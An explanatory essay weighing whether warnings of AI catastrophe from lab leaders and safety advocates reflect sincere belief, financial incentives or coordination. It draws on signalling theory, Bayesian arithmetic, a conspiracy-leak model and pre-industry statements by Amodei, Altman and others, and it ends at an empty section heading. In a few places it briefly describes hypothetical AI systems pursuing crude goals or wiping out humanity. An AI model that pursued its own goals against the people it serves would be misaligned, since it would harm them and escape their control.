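# Why AI-safety advocates and AI labs warn of catastrophe: sincere belief, institutional incentives or coordinated intent

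## What are the three explanations, and who holds them?

AI-risk concern is the view that advanced artificial intelligence could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and that this deserves action now. Academics, some politicians and a small protest movement hold it, but many of its best-known holders work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Heads of these companies have said for years that the technology could end in human extinction, while continuing to build it. In the prospectus for its November 2026 share sale, Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). An early draft gave 80 pages to the risks, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026). The company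 was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day's trading.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, agreed that it could. Observers disagree about how to interpret such warnings. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya saw the episode as a blunder that might prevent the company's share sale (Duprey, 2026, *Chamath Palihapitiya*). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described critics who consider the warnings "fear-based marketing" and lab employees who consider the danger "a clear reality, not hype".

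### Three explanations and the questions behind them

The *sincere-belief explanation* is that people warn of AI catastrophe because they think it is a real possibility. The *incentive explanation* is that people make these warnings, or the warnings spread, because warnings bring money, status, jobs or funding, without any agreement among the people who make them. The *coordination explanation* is that a group has agreed to promote concern about AI risk for an unstated purpose, such as selling products, distracting the public or getting rules written in its favour.

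The three explanations can all be true at once because they answer different questions, though people often argue as if only one could be right. One question is whether Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes his own warnings. Another is why journalists and politicians pick up those warnings more readily than complaints about biased software, and the answer could be the same whether or not Amodei believes them. A third is whether anybody planned all this, which would have to be answered with evidence of meetings and messages. A researcher can be sincere and still owe her job to a donor who funds only people who share the worry. A handful of executives could coordinate the warnings while the staff below them sincerely believed them.

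The explanations conflict in places. Someone who privately thinks the danger is nonsense is not sincere in warning about it, and the same set of warnings cannot come both from an agreement and from people acting separately. The coordination explanation also requires a hidden purpose, not just an agreement. The signatories of an open letter, for example, have coordinated, but they have said publicly what they want.

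The tobacco industry offers a real example of coordination to compare with AI. In December 1953, executives of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to respond to the evidence against smoking by calling for more evidence. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026), Kayser-Bril considers whether the heads of AI companies held a similar secret meeting in the spring of 2023, but thinks it more likely that they saw the power of the extinction story and pushed ahead with it. Kayser-Bril writes for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation concerned with the harm that automated decisions do now, and accuses the companies of duplicity. Even a hostile critic can therefore favour incentives over coordination as the explanation. The incentive explanation can include both cynics who see an opportunity in the extinction story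 and sincere believers who benefit from it.

A view can also spread without a plan or much reward. Fortune (2026) used what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade to help explain why Coxon's post spread so far. In such a cascade, people hear a claim, repeat it, and find it more plausible because they keep encountering it, whether it is true or false.

### The people in question

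The same explanation may not fit everyone who warns of catastrophe. *Independent researchers* are academics and others with no job or shares at a frontier lab. Yoshua Bengio, one of the inventors of deep learning, is among the best known. *Lab staff* receive salaries, and often shares, from the companies they warn about. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. People who have quit a lab are hard to classify because the lab no longer pays them, but they formed many of their views while working there.

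*Company leaders*, such as Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, have the most at stake in how the public and the government see AI. They also decide what their companies do, so outsiders can compare their words with their conduct, which they can't do for a junior engineer. *Funders*, such as Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, donate to safety research and advocacy. Many funders have ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to do good. Nolan notes that many of Anthropic's early employees also came from the movement.

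*Campaigners* want governments to slow or stop the work. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more powerful ones without human help. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now helps run a body that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic "is the most likely company to get everyone killed". People who share the belief can want opposite things done about it, which is one more reason to judge the groups separately.

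### Who says what

Critics on the left mostly argue that the warnings are hype and a distraction. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour borrows the word "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who coined it for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". On this view, an engineer who says that a machine might end the species also implies that it is important enough to deserve enormous investment, and the warning distracts the public from damage that AI is already doing. Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith. He suggests that sincere people go on building what they fear because they think someone worse will develop it if the conscientious don't.

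Others on this side put less weight on good faith. Paris Marx, who hosts a podcast critical of the technology industry, argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that predictions of disaster win press coverage and impress investors. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball calls extinction a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". Tenbarge comes closest to alleging outright coordination, writing in *I don't believe AI will kill us all* (2026) of a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". Because a campaign has organisers, this claim is stronger than Seymour's and needs different evidence.

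Some commentators make no claim about intent. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, thinks the warnings can be both alarm and advertising, because a technology that can wipe out civilization should also be able to manage someone's work emails. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Serazio calls the doomsday talk part of the sale, "intentional or not". Evidence that an executive is sincere doesn't refute this explanation, because it doesn't depend on what the executive thinks.

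Critics on the right distrust the push for regulation and the money behind the safety movement. One fear is regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated firms at the public's expense. Here, large labs would frighten governments into adopting rules that only large labs can meet. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, read Coxon's television interviews as a pitch for government control of AI at home and abroad. The Bull Moose Project, a right-wing advocacy group, goes further in *The $43 Billion Machine*, which describes a small network of effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic who have, by its count, spent $5.9 billion and committed another $37.8 billion. The group objects that the money supports left-of-centre causes and a regulatory agenda aimed at the Trump administration, so it has a partisan interest in finding coordination. A funded network is also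 compatible with all three explanations. Donors who believe in a danger will pay people to work on it, and it is impossible to tell from the sums alone whether they have a hidden aim.

Critics on the left and right often sound alike, but their explanations conflict. If the purpose is distraction, as Kayser-Bril thinks, companies talk about extinction to escape rules on issues such as discrimination and deepfakes, whereas if the purpose is regulatory capture, they do it to obtain rules. A company could try both, welcoming one kind of law and fighting another, but saying that companies warn of extinction "for regulatory reasons" could explain either support or opposition unless the critic specifies the law.

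Investors and analysts also disagree. In *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, Peck (2026) found one analyst who thought the attention from doom talk was just what a company wants before a share sale. An investor reported fears that such talk could lead the White House to take a stake in the company.

Amodei has answered some of this in a post that Fortune (2026) covered in August. He rejected the idea that he is responsible for the public's sense of doom, and pointed out that Anthropic has backed policies that slow frontier companies and give smaller rivals an advantage. He also conceded that AI tends to concentrate power, though he did not blame regulation for that. He has the most to gain from being believed, so the policies themselves are better evidence than his account of them.

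Some people who accept the sincere-belief explanation think the belief itself is wrong. In *Some of All Fears* (2026), Sharp allows that AI leaders may be well-intentioned and sincere, but calls them "zealous ideologues", clever people with limited experience outside their own industry and city. Because Sharp's complaint is about their judgement, refuting it would require showing that they are right, or at least have a good record, not just that they are honest.

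### Alexander's case against a plot

The fullest recent reply to the suspicious explanations of these warnings is *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026). He wrote it after Amodei and others had begun to call for pacing, the proposal that frontier labs jointly slow AI development, with government backing. Alexander addresses three claims: that companies talk about danger to make the product look powerful, that they do it to distract from nearer harms, and that they want regulators to shut out all but a few large firms. He calls all three "clearly false" and gives three reasons.

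Alexander's first argument is that experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites a survey of AI researchers, mostly academics, as well as Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger, and several people who kept warning after they quit AI labs. If the worry came from corporate interest, it should be less common among people without that interest. His second argument is that Amodei was discussing the risk from superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and while he had no job in technology, so his belief cannot have come from a wish to sell a product. Alexander's third argument is that the plots, if real, would be "incredibly dumb", because a company that wanted to sell software or win favourable rules would have chosen a better method than announcing that it might kill its customers.

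Alexander is not neutral in this debate. He has long been sympathetic to effective altruism, and in 2025 he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid and dangerous AI progress, with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the former lab employees whose resignations he cites. That is no reason to dismiss his evidence, which others can check. If it held up completely, it would be strong evidence against the idea that companies invented the worry, but much weaker evidence against Serazio's view, since people can sincerely hold an old, widely shared belief and still express it more loudly once there is money in it.

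### What motive can and cannot settle

Even if every executive had been lying, it would not follow that AI is safe. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to reject a claim because of where it came from, without looking at the reasons for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want the race to superintelligence stopped, make this point in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that whether chief executives can raise money by talking about danger may help people judge how far to trust the executives, but it reveals little about how a very intelligent machine would behave. It would also be a mistake to conclude that Coxon is right because he is sincere.

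Seymour's essay contains both kinds of argument. He argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat has, and that stories of machines scheming against their makers rest on a confusion about this. If he is right, that bears on whether AI-risk concern is well founded, and it would do so equally if an AI executive had made the argument. His account of who profits from the story bears only on why people tell it.

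Motive matters when listeners have to take someone's word, because the speaker's character and interests are then part of the evidence. Outsiders can repeat a published experiment, but they can't check much of what lab employees know. Axios points out that these employees work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, and with early training data on future models months ahead. Their personal estimates are even harder to check. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026) that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 percent, and that the TechCrunch editor Anthony Ha objected that such a figure looks like a subjective probability with no calculation behind it that anyone could verify.

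Probability theory shows how large a part. A warning should move a listener according to how much likelier the speaker is to give it if the danger is real than if it is not:

$$\frac{P(\text{danger}\mid\text{warning})}{P(\text{no danger}\mid\text{warning})}=\frac{P(\text{danger})}{P(\text{no danger})}\times\frac{P(\text{warning}\mid\text{danger})}{P(\text{warning}\mid\text{no danger})}$$

Suppose a listener initially thinks the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent, and an executive would give the warning with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.3 if it were not. (These figures are invented.) The ratio of the two probabilities is 3, so the warning should raise the listener's estimate to about 14 percent. Now suppose the warning sells so much software that the executive would give it with probability 0.9 in either case. The ratio is then 1, and the listener should stay at 5 percent.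 The motive makes the warning useless as evidence, but it doesn't push the estimate below 5 percent, which people who argue from motive tend to overlook.

Warnings from an honest person with poor judgement can be as unreliable as warnings from a dishonest one. Sharp recalls that in 2019 Amodei and other OpenAI researchers thought the language model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. If that was a false alarm, they are more likely to warn of danger when there is none. Reassurance from people with a stake in AI calls for the same caution. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, says he is not worried, but he runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion.

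## What evidence could tell belief, incentive and coordination apart?

The arithmetic that shows how much a warning should change a listener's beliefs can also be used to compare explanations of the motives behind it. The *likelihood ratio* is then the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is true.

Suppose an observer thinks a lab employee is equally likely to believe in the danger or to be pretending, and the employee then resigns, giving the danger as the reason. If a sincere person in that job had a 5 percent chance of doing this and a pretender had a 0.5 percent chance (all the numbers here are invented), the resignation would be 10 times as likely from a sincere employee. The observer's even odds would become 10 to 1 in favour of sincerity, or about 91 percent. The resignation can be strong evidence even though 95 percent of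 sincere employees would have stayed, because it is much rarer among pretenders. If the employee had only issued a public warning, and believers and pretenders were both 60 percent likely to do so, the odds would have stayed even.

People who stay are also evidence, though each one is only weak evidence. A sincere employee stays with a probability of 95 percent and a pretender with 99.5 percent, so one person staying favours pretence only slightly, with a ratio of sincere to pretender of about 0.95. But if all of a hundred employees stayed, the evidence would favour pretence by about 100 to 1, because a hundred believers would all stay 0.6 percent of the time and a hundred pretenders 61 percent of the time. An observer therefore needs to count both the people who left and the people who stayed. The calculation also assumes that the hundred decide separately; if three friends leave together,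 their departures are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

The argument depends mostly on the second number, the 0.5 percent. If a pretender who quit could expect a book contract or backing for a new company, the figure might be 3 percent, and the ratio would fall from 10 to less than 2. People can easily check that an executive's behaviour fits their own theory and forget to ask how often an executive of the opposite kind would do the same.

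The resignation helps to separate belief from pretence, but it is almost no evidence of whether labs and donors favour people who already worry about catastrophe. That preference would produce a *selection effect*, a pattern that comes from who joins, stays or gets funded, without anyone changing their mind.

### Why talk is weak evidence

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if making it carries no direct penalty, whether it is true or false. Cheap talk can still be informative. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender and a receiver who responds to the sender's message with an action that affects them both. In the model, the sender reports only a range that contains the truth, and the message tends to be more informative when the two want similar things.

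An example in Wolitzky's MIT *Lecture 4* (2024) can be applied to warnings. Suppose the true danger is 0, ¼, ½ or ¾, and the listener wants precautions of exactly that size, while the speaker wants them 3/16 larger. If the listener believed every report, a speaker who knew the danger was 0 would report ¼, because precautions of ¼ exceed what the speaker wants by only 1/16, while precautions of 0 fall short by 3/16. The listener therefore can't take exact reports at face value.

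A less precise message can still be credible. Suppose the four levels of danger are equally likely and the speaker says only "none" or "some". A listener who hears "some" takes precautions of ½, the average of the three remaining levels. That is 5/16 more than a speaker who knows there is no danger wants, so this speaker does better by saying "none". In this example, then, someone with a known bias towards alarm can credibly report that there is a danger, but not how large it is. That is one reason to put less weight on an executive's exact *p(doom)* (a personal estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) than on the executive's saying that there is a danger at all.

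Listeners learn nothing from what a speaker says if the speaker wants the same reaction whatever the truth is. In *Signaling Games*, Sobel (2007) gives the example of job applicants. Able and less able applicants both want the higher wage, so both will say they are able, and the employer should ignore what they say. Warnings of extinction would be just as uninformative if executives used them only to impress investors.

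This is hard to apply because AI executives address investors, customers, recruits and governments all at once. The same warning may impress one investor and make another worry about nationalisation. If warnings lose a company money overall, they aren't cheap talk, and continuing to make them for years is some evidence of belief. A forecast with a date is also riskier to make than a vague one, because it can be publicly proved wrong.

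### What makes a signal costly

Acts are better evidence of belief than words when they require a greater sacrifice from a pretender than from a believer. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked this out for employers who can see an applicant's diploma but not their productivity. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1, in money and effort, and the more productive ones half as much. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units of education and 1 to everyone else. Because the diploma raises pay by 1, it is worth getting for the less productive workers only if *y\** is below 1, and for the more productive ones only if *y\** is below 2. The diploma therefore separates the two groups when *y\** is between 1 and 2. It is useless as evidence if the employer asks for half a unit,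 because everyone gets it, or for three units, because no one does.

A *costly signal* of AI-risk concern is likewise an act that is a much greater sacrifice for someone who does not hold the belief. Spending a lot of money is not enough, because a cynical billionaire could give $10 million to safety research as easily as a sincere one, and would gain some goodwill. Giving up shares in a frontier lab is a better test. A researcher who thinks the company may help to kill everyone has reason to value its shares less than a colleague who thinks the danger is nonsense. The researcher may also find the work hard to live with, and Spence counts such psychic costs along with the money.

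Not making a sacrifice also reveals little about a person's beliefs if the sacrifice is so large that few believers would make it. For example, a chief executive may sincerely think that closing the company would only hand the field to someone more reckless. But that view is also convenient for the executive, so keeping the company open can't show whether the executive sincerely holds it.

Spence separates signals, which people can alter, from *indices*, such as race, which he treats as fixed. Old statements resemble indices because an executive who warns of catastrophe now can't go back and give the same warning ten years ago, before there was anything to sell.

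### Which kinds of evidence count for most

Interviews are the weakest evidence of whether someone believes a warning or is pretending to, because the speaker chooses the words, knows the audience and risks little by saying something false.

Legal filings are far better evidence of who owns a company, who controls it and how it makes its money than of whether its founders believe their warnings. Misstatements in filings can bring lawsuits, but in the case of warnings, shareholders sue mostly over dangers that a company left out. Lawyers therefore include remote dangers too, and a line about extinction in a prospectus may reflect their caution more than the founders' beliefs.

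Anonymous surveys remove most of the reward for giving a fashionable answer, since nobody can connect the answer with the person. But people who are worried about AI may be more likely to respond, and even a survey of several thousand researchers can't show what the labs' chief executives think.

Private papers are stronger evidence about an individual's motives, provided the writer wasn't trying to persuade anyone. An email that tries to recruit a famous scientist is a sales pitch, and executives who expect lawsuits write with a judge in mind. Notes and messages between people who already agree are better. Private papers are also the best evidence of whether a group secretly agreed on something, because little else can show an agreement directly.

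The laws that a company supports or opposes can be even stronger evidence, depending on whom those laws burden. Self-interest is an unlikely reason for a company to support a rule that slows it down and exempts its smaller rivals. It would easily explain support for a licensing system that only large companies can afford, though a large company that sincerely feared catastrophe might want that system too. A company can also praise a bill in public while its lobbyists try to remove the bill's main provisions, so a press release about a law is not much better evidence than an interview.

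The strongest evidence of sincere belief is money or power that someone gave up and did not get back, so it helps to look at what the person did next. If a researcher gave up $2 million in shares and joined another lab for $3 million, the move is poor evidence of belief, because ambition would also explain it.

### Would somebody have talked?

A common reply to accusations of a plot is that it would have leaked by now. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, turned that reply into a formula:

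$$L = 1-e^{-t\left(1-(1-p)^{N}\right)}$$

Here *L* is the probability that at least one insider exposes the plot within *t* years, *N* is the number of people who know about it, and *p* is the probability that any one of them exposes it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The probability that one person keeps the secret for a year is 1 − *p*, and the probability that all of them do is (1 − *p*) to the power *N*. The chance of a leak in a single year is 1 minus that probability. Grimes uses this figure as the average number of leaks per year in a Poisson process, the standard model for rare and independent events. The exponential term is the probability that *t* years pass without a leak.

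Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that insiders exposed: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme (up to 30,000 people, six years); the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from men with syphilis (6,700 people, 25 years); and the FBI's use of worthless forensic tests (500 people, six years). He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out, and got values of 4.09, 4.20 and 245 in a million per person per year. He used the lowest because it was the most favourable to conspirators.

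Grimes meant the model for vast plots, such as a faked moon landing with 411,000 participants. Under Grimes's model, a plot that size would have a 95 percent chance of being exposed in less than four years. A plot the size of the AI industry's safety-minded workforce would take much longer to reach the same chance of exposure.

| People who know | Chance of a leak in 10 years, lowest *p* | Chance of a leak in 10 years, highest *p* |
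|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 33% | over 99% |

These figures can be converted into likelihood ratios. If a plot of 1,000 people had a 4 percent chance of leaking within ten years, ten years of silence was 96 percent likely with the plot and certain without it. The ratio is 0.96, so the silence is almost no evidence against a plot. For 10,000 people, the chance of a leak is 33 percent and the ratio is 0.67, which would move even odds to about 3 to 2 against a plot. A plot begun in the spring of 2023 has had less than four years to leak, and under the model the chance of a leak in that time is about 1.5 percent for 1,000 people.

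The paper had a mathematical error that doesn't affect these numbers. nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, pointed out that the original formula fails when the number of conspirators changes over time. Some of the published curves showed the probability that a plot had already been exposed falling as members died, which is impossible. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the formula with an integral for those cases. With a constant *N*, the equation above still holds, and so does the estimate of *p*. One oddity remains in the equation, which caps the yearly chance of a leak at 1 and so gives even a plot of a million people a 37 percent chance of surviving its first year. This makes hardly any difference for plots of 10,000 people or fewer at the lowest *p*.

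The value of *p* is a bigger problem. Martin Robbins, another commenter, objected that nobody can get a general figure from three cases when one is more than 50 times larger than the other two. The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none. Grimes also counted the entire staff of the NSA as conspirators, although far fewer would have known about PRISM, which makes *p* too low. But he used only secrets that came out, which makes it too high. Hagen (2022) argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that nobody can count the secrets people have kept, so nobody knows what share of secrets come out.

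Hagen adds that a leak doesn't always expose a plot. Lloyd Jowers confessed to a small part in the killing of Martin Luther King and implicated government agencies. A civil jury agreed, but the government dismissed the matter and the press largely ignored it. Hagen uses the case to show that a confession can fail to settle a question, not that Jowers was telling the truth. A plot may also need to stay secret only until it succeeds, so a campaign to get one law passed could work even if it came to light the following year.

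People in AI might talk more readily than NSA staff because they change employers often, and rival companies and reporters would welcome the story. The philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy *defectible* if its members would lose little and gain much by betraying it, and anyone who leaked a memo proving that the extinction warnings were a hoax would become famous. But employees with valuable shares have a lot to lose. If the true *p* is near the top of Grimes's range, a secret known to 1,000 people would probably have come out within ten years. This conclusion depends on a judgement about the industry, not on the 4-in-a-million figure.

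The most important number is *N*, which counts only people who know about the deception. If five chief executives had agreed to frighten the public, their thousands of employees could repeat the warnings in good faith and have nothing to reveal. Ross therefore concludes in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that arguments from leaks can't rule out a small conspiracy that never needs to recruit. They are still a decent answer to the claim that the whole field knows about the deception.

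They also don't apply to open coordination. Companies can found a trade association, and donors can publish their grants and hold conferences, without keeping any secrets. In *Secrecy and Conspiracy*, Dentith and Orr (2018) question whether even conspiracies have to be secret at the start. If open coordination had a hidden purpose, only that purpose would need to be secret, and perhaps very few people would know it.

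### When is a conspiracy theory unwarranted?

The philosopher Brian Keeley proposed a different test, based on what a theory has to assume in order to survive. *Of Conspiracy Theories* (Keeley, 1999) defines a conspiracy theory as an explanation of an event by the actions of a small group working in secret. By that definition, many conspiracy theories are true. Keeley lists five features of the unwarranted kind: it contradicts an official or obvious account, attributes wicked intentions to the plotters, connects events that seem unrelated, treats the truth as a well-guarded secret, and relies on what he calls *errant data*. But Watergate had all five, and so did the Iran-Contra affair, in which American officials secretly sold arms to Iran and sent money to Nicaraguan rebels. Keeley concludes that no checklist can sort good conspiracy theories from bad ones in advance.

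Errant data are facts that the accepted account leaves unexplained or that seem to contradict it. The usual example in this dispute is that people who say AI might kill everyone keep building it. A secret commercial motive would explain this neatly, but Keeley warns against trusting such neat explanations too much. Some of the data about any event are wrong, and people do inconsistent things for no hidden reason, so a theory that accounts for everything is somewhat suspect. The contradiction still needs explaining, though not necessarily by a plot.

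Keeley thinks the fault in a conspiracy theory is the amount of distrust it comes to require, not that it is unfalsifiable, as people often complain. Real conspirators do destroy evidence and plant false trails, so an investigator who dropped the Watergate story at the first piece of contrary evidence would have been wrong. Keeley's example is the theory that the federal firearms bureau, the BATF, had a hidden part in the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. At first only some agents and their bosses had to be lying. When the FBI investigated and reported no such involvement, the FBI had to be lying too, and then so did the reporters who had found nothing. The longer the search fails, the more people have to be lying, until a believer has no reason to trust anybody.

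A theory about AI companies could expand in the same way. It might start with the claim that a few executives invented the danger to sell software. If academics with no shares turn out to be worried too, the theory's defenders could say that donors paid them. They could also say that former employees who repeat the warning after leaving staged their resignations, and that executives whose old emails match their public statements wrote those emails for show. Any of these claims could be true, and evidence for one would be worth having. But adding conspirators only to rescue the theory also raises *N* in Grimes's formula, and with it the chance that one of them would have talked.

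People who believe the executives are sincere can make the same mistake, and they stop testing that belief if they accept an excuse every time a company's conduct seems to contradict it. They may say that a company lobbied against a safety law because the law was badly drafted, broke a promise because competition forced it to, and hired lobbyists from the other side because that is how Washington works.

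Dentith (2022), in *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, defends *particularism*, the view that each conspiracy theory should be judged on its own evidence. Dentith counts Keeley as an ally and disagrees with him only about how much follows when a theory has been around for a while and investigators have found nothing. Dentith thinks this justifies only a weak suspicion, which is a reason to spend time on more promising theories but doesn't prove this one false. Stronger suspicion requires investigating the case itself. Keeley was writing only four years after the bombing, and Dentith doubts that this was long enough, since many journalists probably thought for years that the first Watergate reports were poorly evidenced. Hagen more harshly criticizes Keeley's claim that it is implausible that no BATF agent would have told a lover or relative, calling it personal incredulity presented as fact,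 since outsiders rarely hear what people tell their families.

The particularist is right that calling a claim about AI companies a conspiracy theory does not refute it. Companies have conspired before, and courts did not force the release of most of the tobacco industry's internal papers until the 1990s, some four decades after the Plaza Hotel meeting. Keeley's test is still useful for tracking how much a theory's supporters have had to add to it since it began.

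### What each explanation predicts

Incentives are harder to distinguish from coordination than belief is from pretence, because both incentives and coordination can lead many people to say the same profitable thing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories*, Karl Popper thought that few conspiracies succeed, because things rarely turn out as intended, and that social science should explain unintended consequences. If a warning raises an AI company's value, that may be one such consequence. Competition law faces a similar problem. Firms that raise their prices in the same week may have made an agreement or may just be watching each other, so American courts require more than parallel price rises before they infer an agreement. For AI warnings, the additional evidence of coordination would be a message that assigns roles, a payment that compensates a member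 for a loss, or a punishment for departing from the agreed message.

The incentive column in the table describes what to expect if rewards are the main reason for the warnings, whether or not the people giving them believe what they say. Where two columns contain similar predictions, the evidence can't distinguish between those explanations.

| Evidence | Sincere belief | Incentives | Coordination |
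|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The worry predates the money and shifts with technical results | Warnings get louder when they pay and quieter when they cost | Several organisations change their message together, with no public event to explain it |
| Outsiders | Experts with no stake worry too | Worry is commoner where it brings jobs, grants or status | Outsiders join in mainly after the group recruits or pays them |
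| Private papers | The same fears appear in private | Fears, real or not, appear beside talk of what the warnings bring in | Papers show an agreed line and a purpose the group hides from the public |
| Sacrifices | Some people give up money or power and don't get it back | Sacrifices are few, and most pay off later in status or a better job | Members make sacrifices for show, and the group covers their losses |
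| Lobbying | Companies back rules that bind them, even at a net cost | Each company backs rules that hurt its rivals more and resists the rest | Companies back a joint plan, even when one of them loses by it |
| Funding | Donors also pay for work that could show the danger is small | Money flows to people who share the worry, and doubters struggle to get it | Donors dictate the message and conceal their aim |

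## What did lab leaders say before they had companies, and in private?

If people warn of AI catastrophe because they believe in it, some of them should have done so before they could profit from it, and they should say much the same thing in private. A few old essays and interviews, along with documents from a lawsuit between OpenAI's founders, provide evidence on both points.

### Warnings from before the companies

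The worry is older than the AI industry. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, wrote that the first "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In 2002 Nick Bostrom, an academic philosopher, listed badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity might end. His dense book on the subject, *Superintelligence*, became a best-seller in 2014, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). By then Yudkowsky had spent more than a decade at a small non-profit, the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), arguing that nobody knew how to make such a machine safe.

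Good, Bostrom and Yudkowsky had no AI product to sell, but their ideas reached people who later ran or financed AI labs. Tallinn, who went on to invest in DeepMind and Anthropic, told Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell in a May 2011 call that the Singularity Institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention. He added that the AI developers he had talked to weren't necessarily aware of it, according to their notes of the call (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

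Shane Legg raised the possibility of disaster from AI in his 2008 doctoral thesis, two years before he helped to start DeepMind. In 2011, when DeepMind did not yet have a product, he told a questioner on the forum LessWrong that AI was his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind.

Dario Amodei's case is more complicated than his defenders suggest. Alexander writes that AI company leaders were giving "the exact same warnings" before they had AI companies, and cites a conversation about MIRI's strategy on 27 October 2013, when Amodei was a post-doctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. Amodei spent much of that conversation disagreeing with Yudkowsky, according to the summary MIRI (2014) published with all the participants' approval. He and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, found it implausible that AI would fail in ways like Yudkowsky's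 example of an AI that learns to make people smile and ends up covering the universe with smiley faces.

Amodei gives his reasons in MIRI's edited transcript. He thought that an AI able to make people smile would need a detailed model of what makes them happy, so it would be odd for its programmers to give it such a crude goal. He doubted that an AI would be dangerous just because it used opaque statistical methods. He also suggested that many AIs capable of ending the world would first make mistakes that stopped them from working. He was hopeful about governments because NASA took asteroids seriously and the Pentagon's research agency had once declined to fund synthetic biology over safety concerns. But he agreed that keeping a general AI within limits would be much harder than making a Mars rover reliable.

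In 2013 Amodei thought the problem was real enough to argue about in detail, but he wasn't giving the warnings he gives now. Alexander is still right that Amodei didn't take up the subject to sell software, and it is hard to see what he could have gained by telling a worried non-profit that its main examples were unconvincing. But the 2013 transcript can't explain his later alarm, which grew while he was working in the industry. He may have learned something there, or he may have found that the view suited his new surroundings.

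In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, Sam Altman was head of the start-up investor Y Combinator. That month he wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He explained that it might wipe people out in pursuit of some other goal, with no more ill will than people feel when they wash bacteria off their hands. That June he told a conference that AI would probably destroy the world, but that there would be "great companies" before it did. Galef (2015) reported in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* that he also said he might commit $100 billion to AI safety research if he were president.

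### Could a warning pay before there was revenue?

Warnings can bring donations and status long before anyone has a product, but in August 2015 the donations were small. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and Bostrom's institute at Oxford at about $1 million each. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, had recently given $10 million for research on AI risks. This funding was enough to pay some salaries, including Yudkowsky's, so his warnings were not entirely free of financial incentive, but it gave an ambitious person little reason to enter the field.

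Warning about AI could also annoy powerful people. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* retells a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, in which Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg feared that lawmakers would come to see companies like his as dangerous.

The donation theory fits Altman better than Amodei. On 25 May 2015, three months after his blog post, Altman emailed Musk to suggest a "Manhattan Project for AI". *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation on LessWrong, reproduces the message. Musk had already warned publicly about AI and donated to safety research, and he eventually gave OpenAI $38 million. The post could therefore have been meant to attract his money, though someone who sincerely feared AI and wanted to act might well have written the same post and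 approached the same donor.

The early statements are also not independent. Altman's post recommends Bostrom's book, Amodei had argued with Yudkowsky in person, and Tallinn had learned of the problem from Yudkowsky's institute. The statements are therefore weaker evidence that the danger is real than their number might suggest. These connections weaken them less as evidence about motive, because people can sincerely believe things they learned from someone else.

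### What OpenAI's founders wrote to one another

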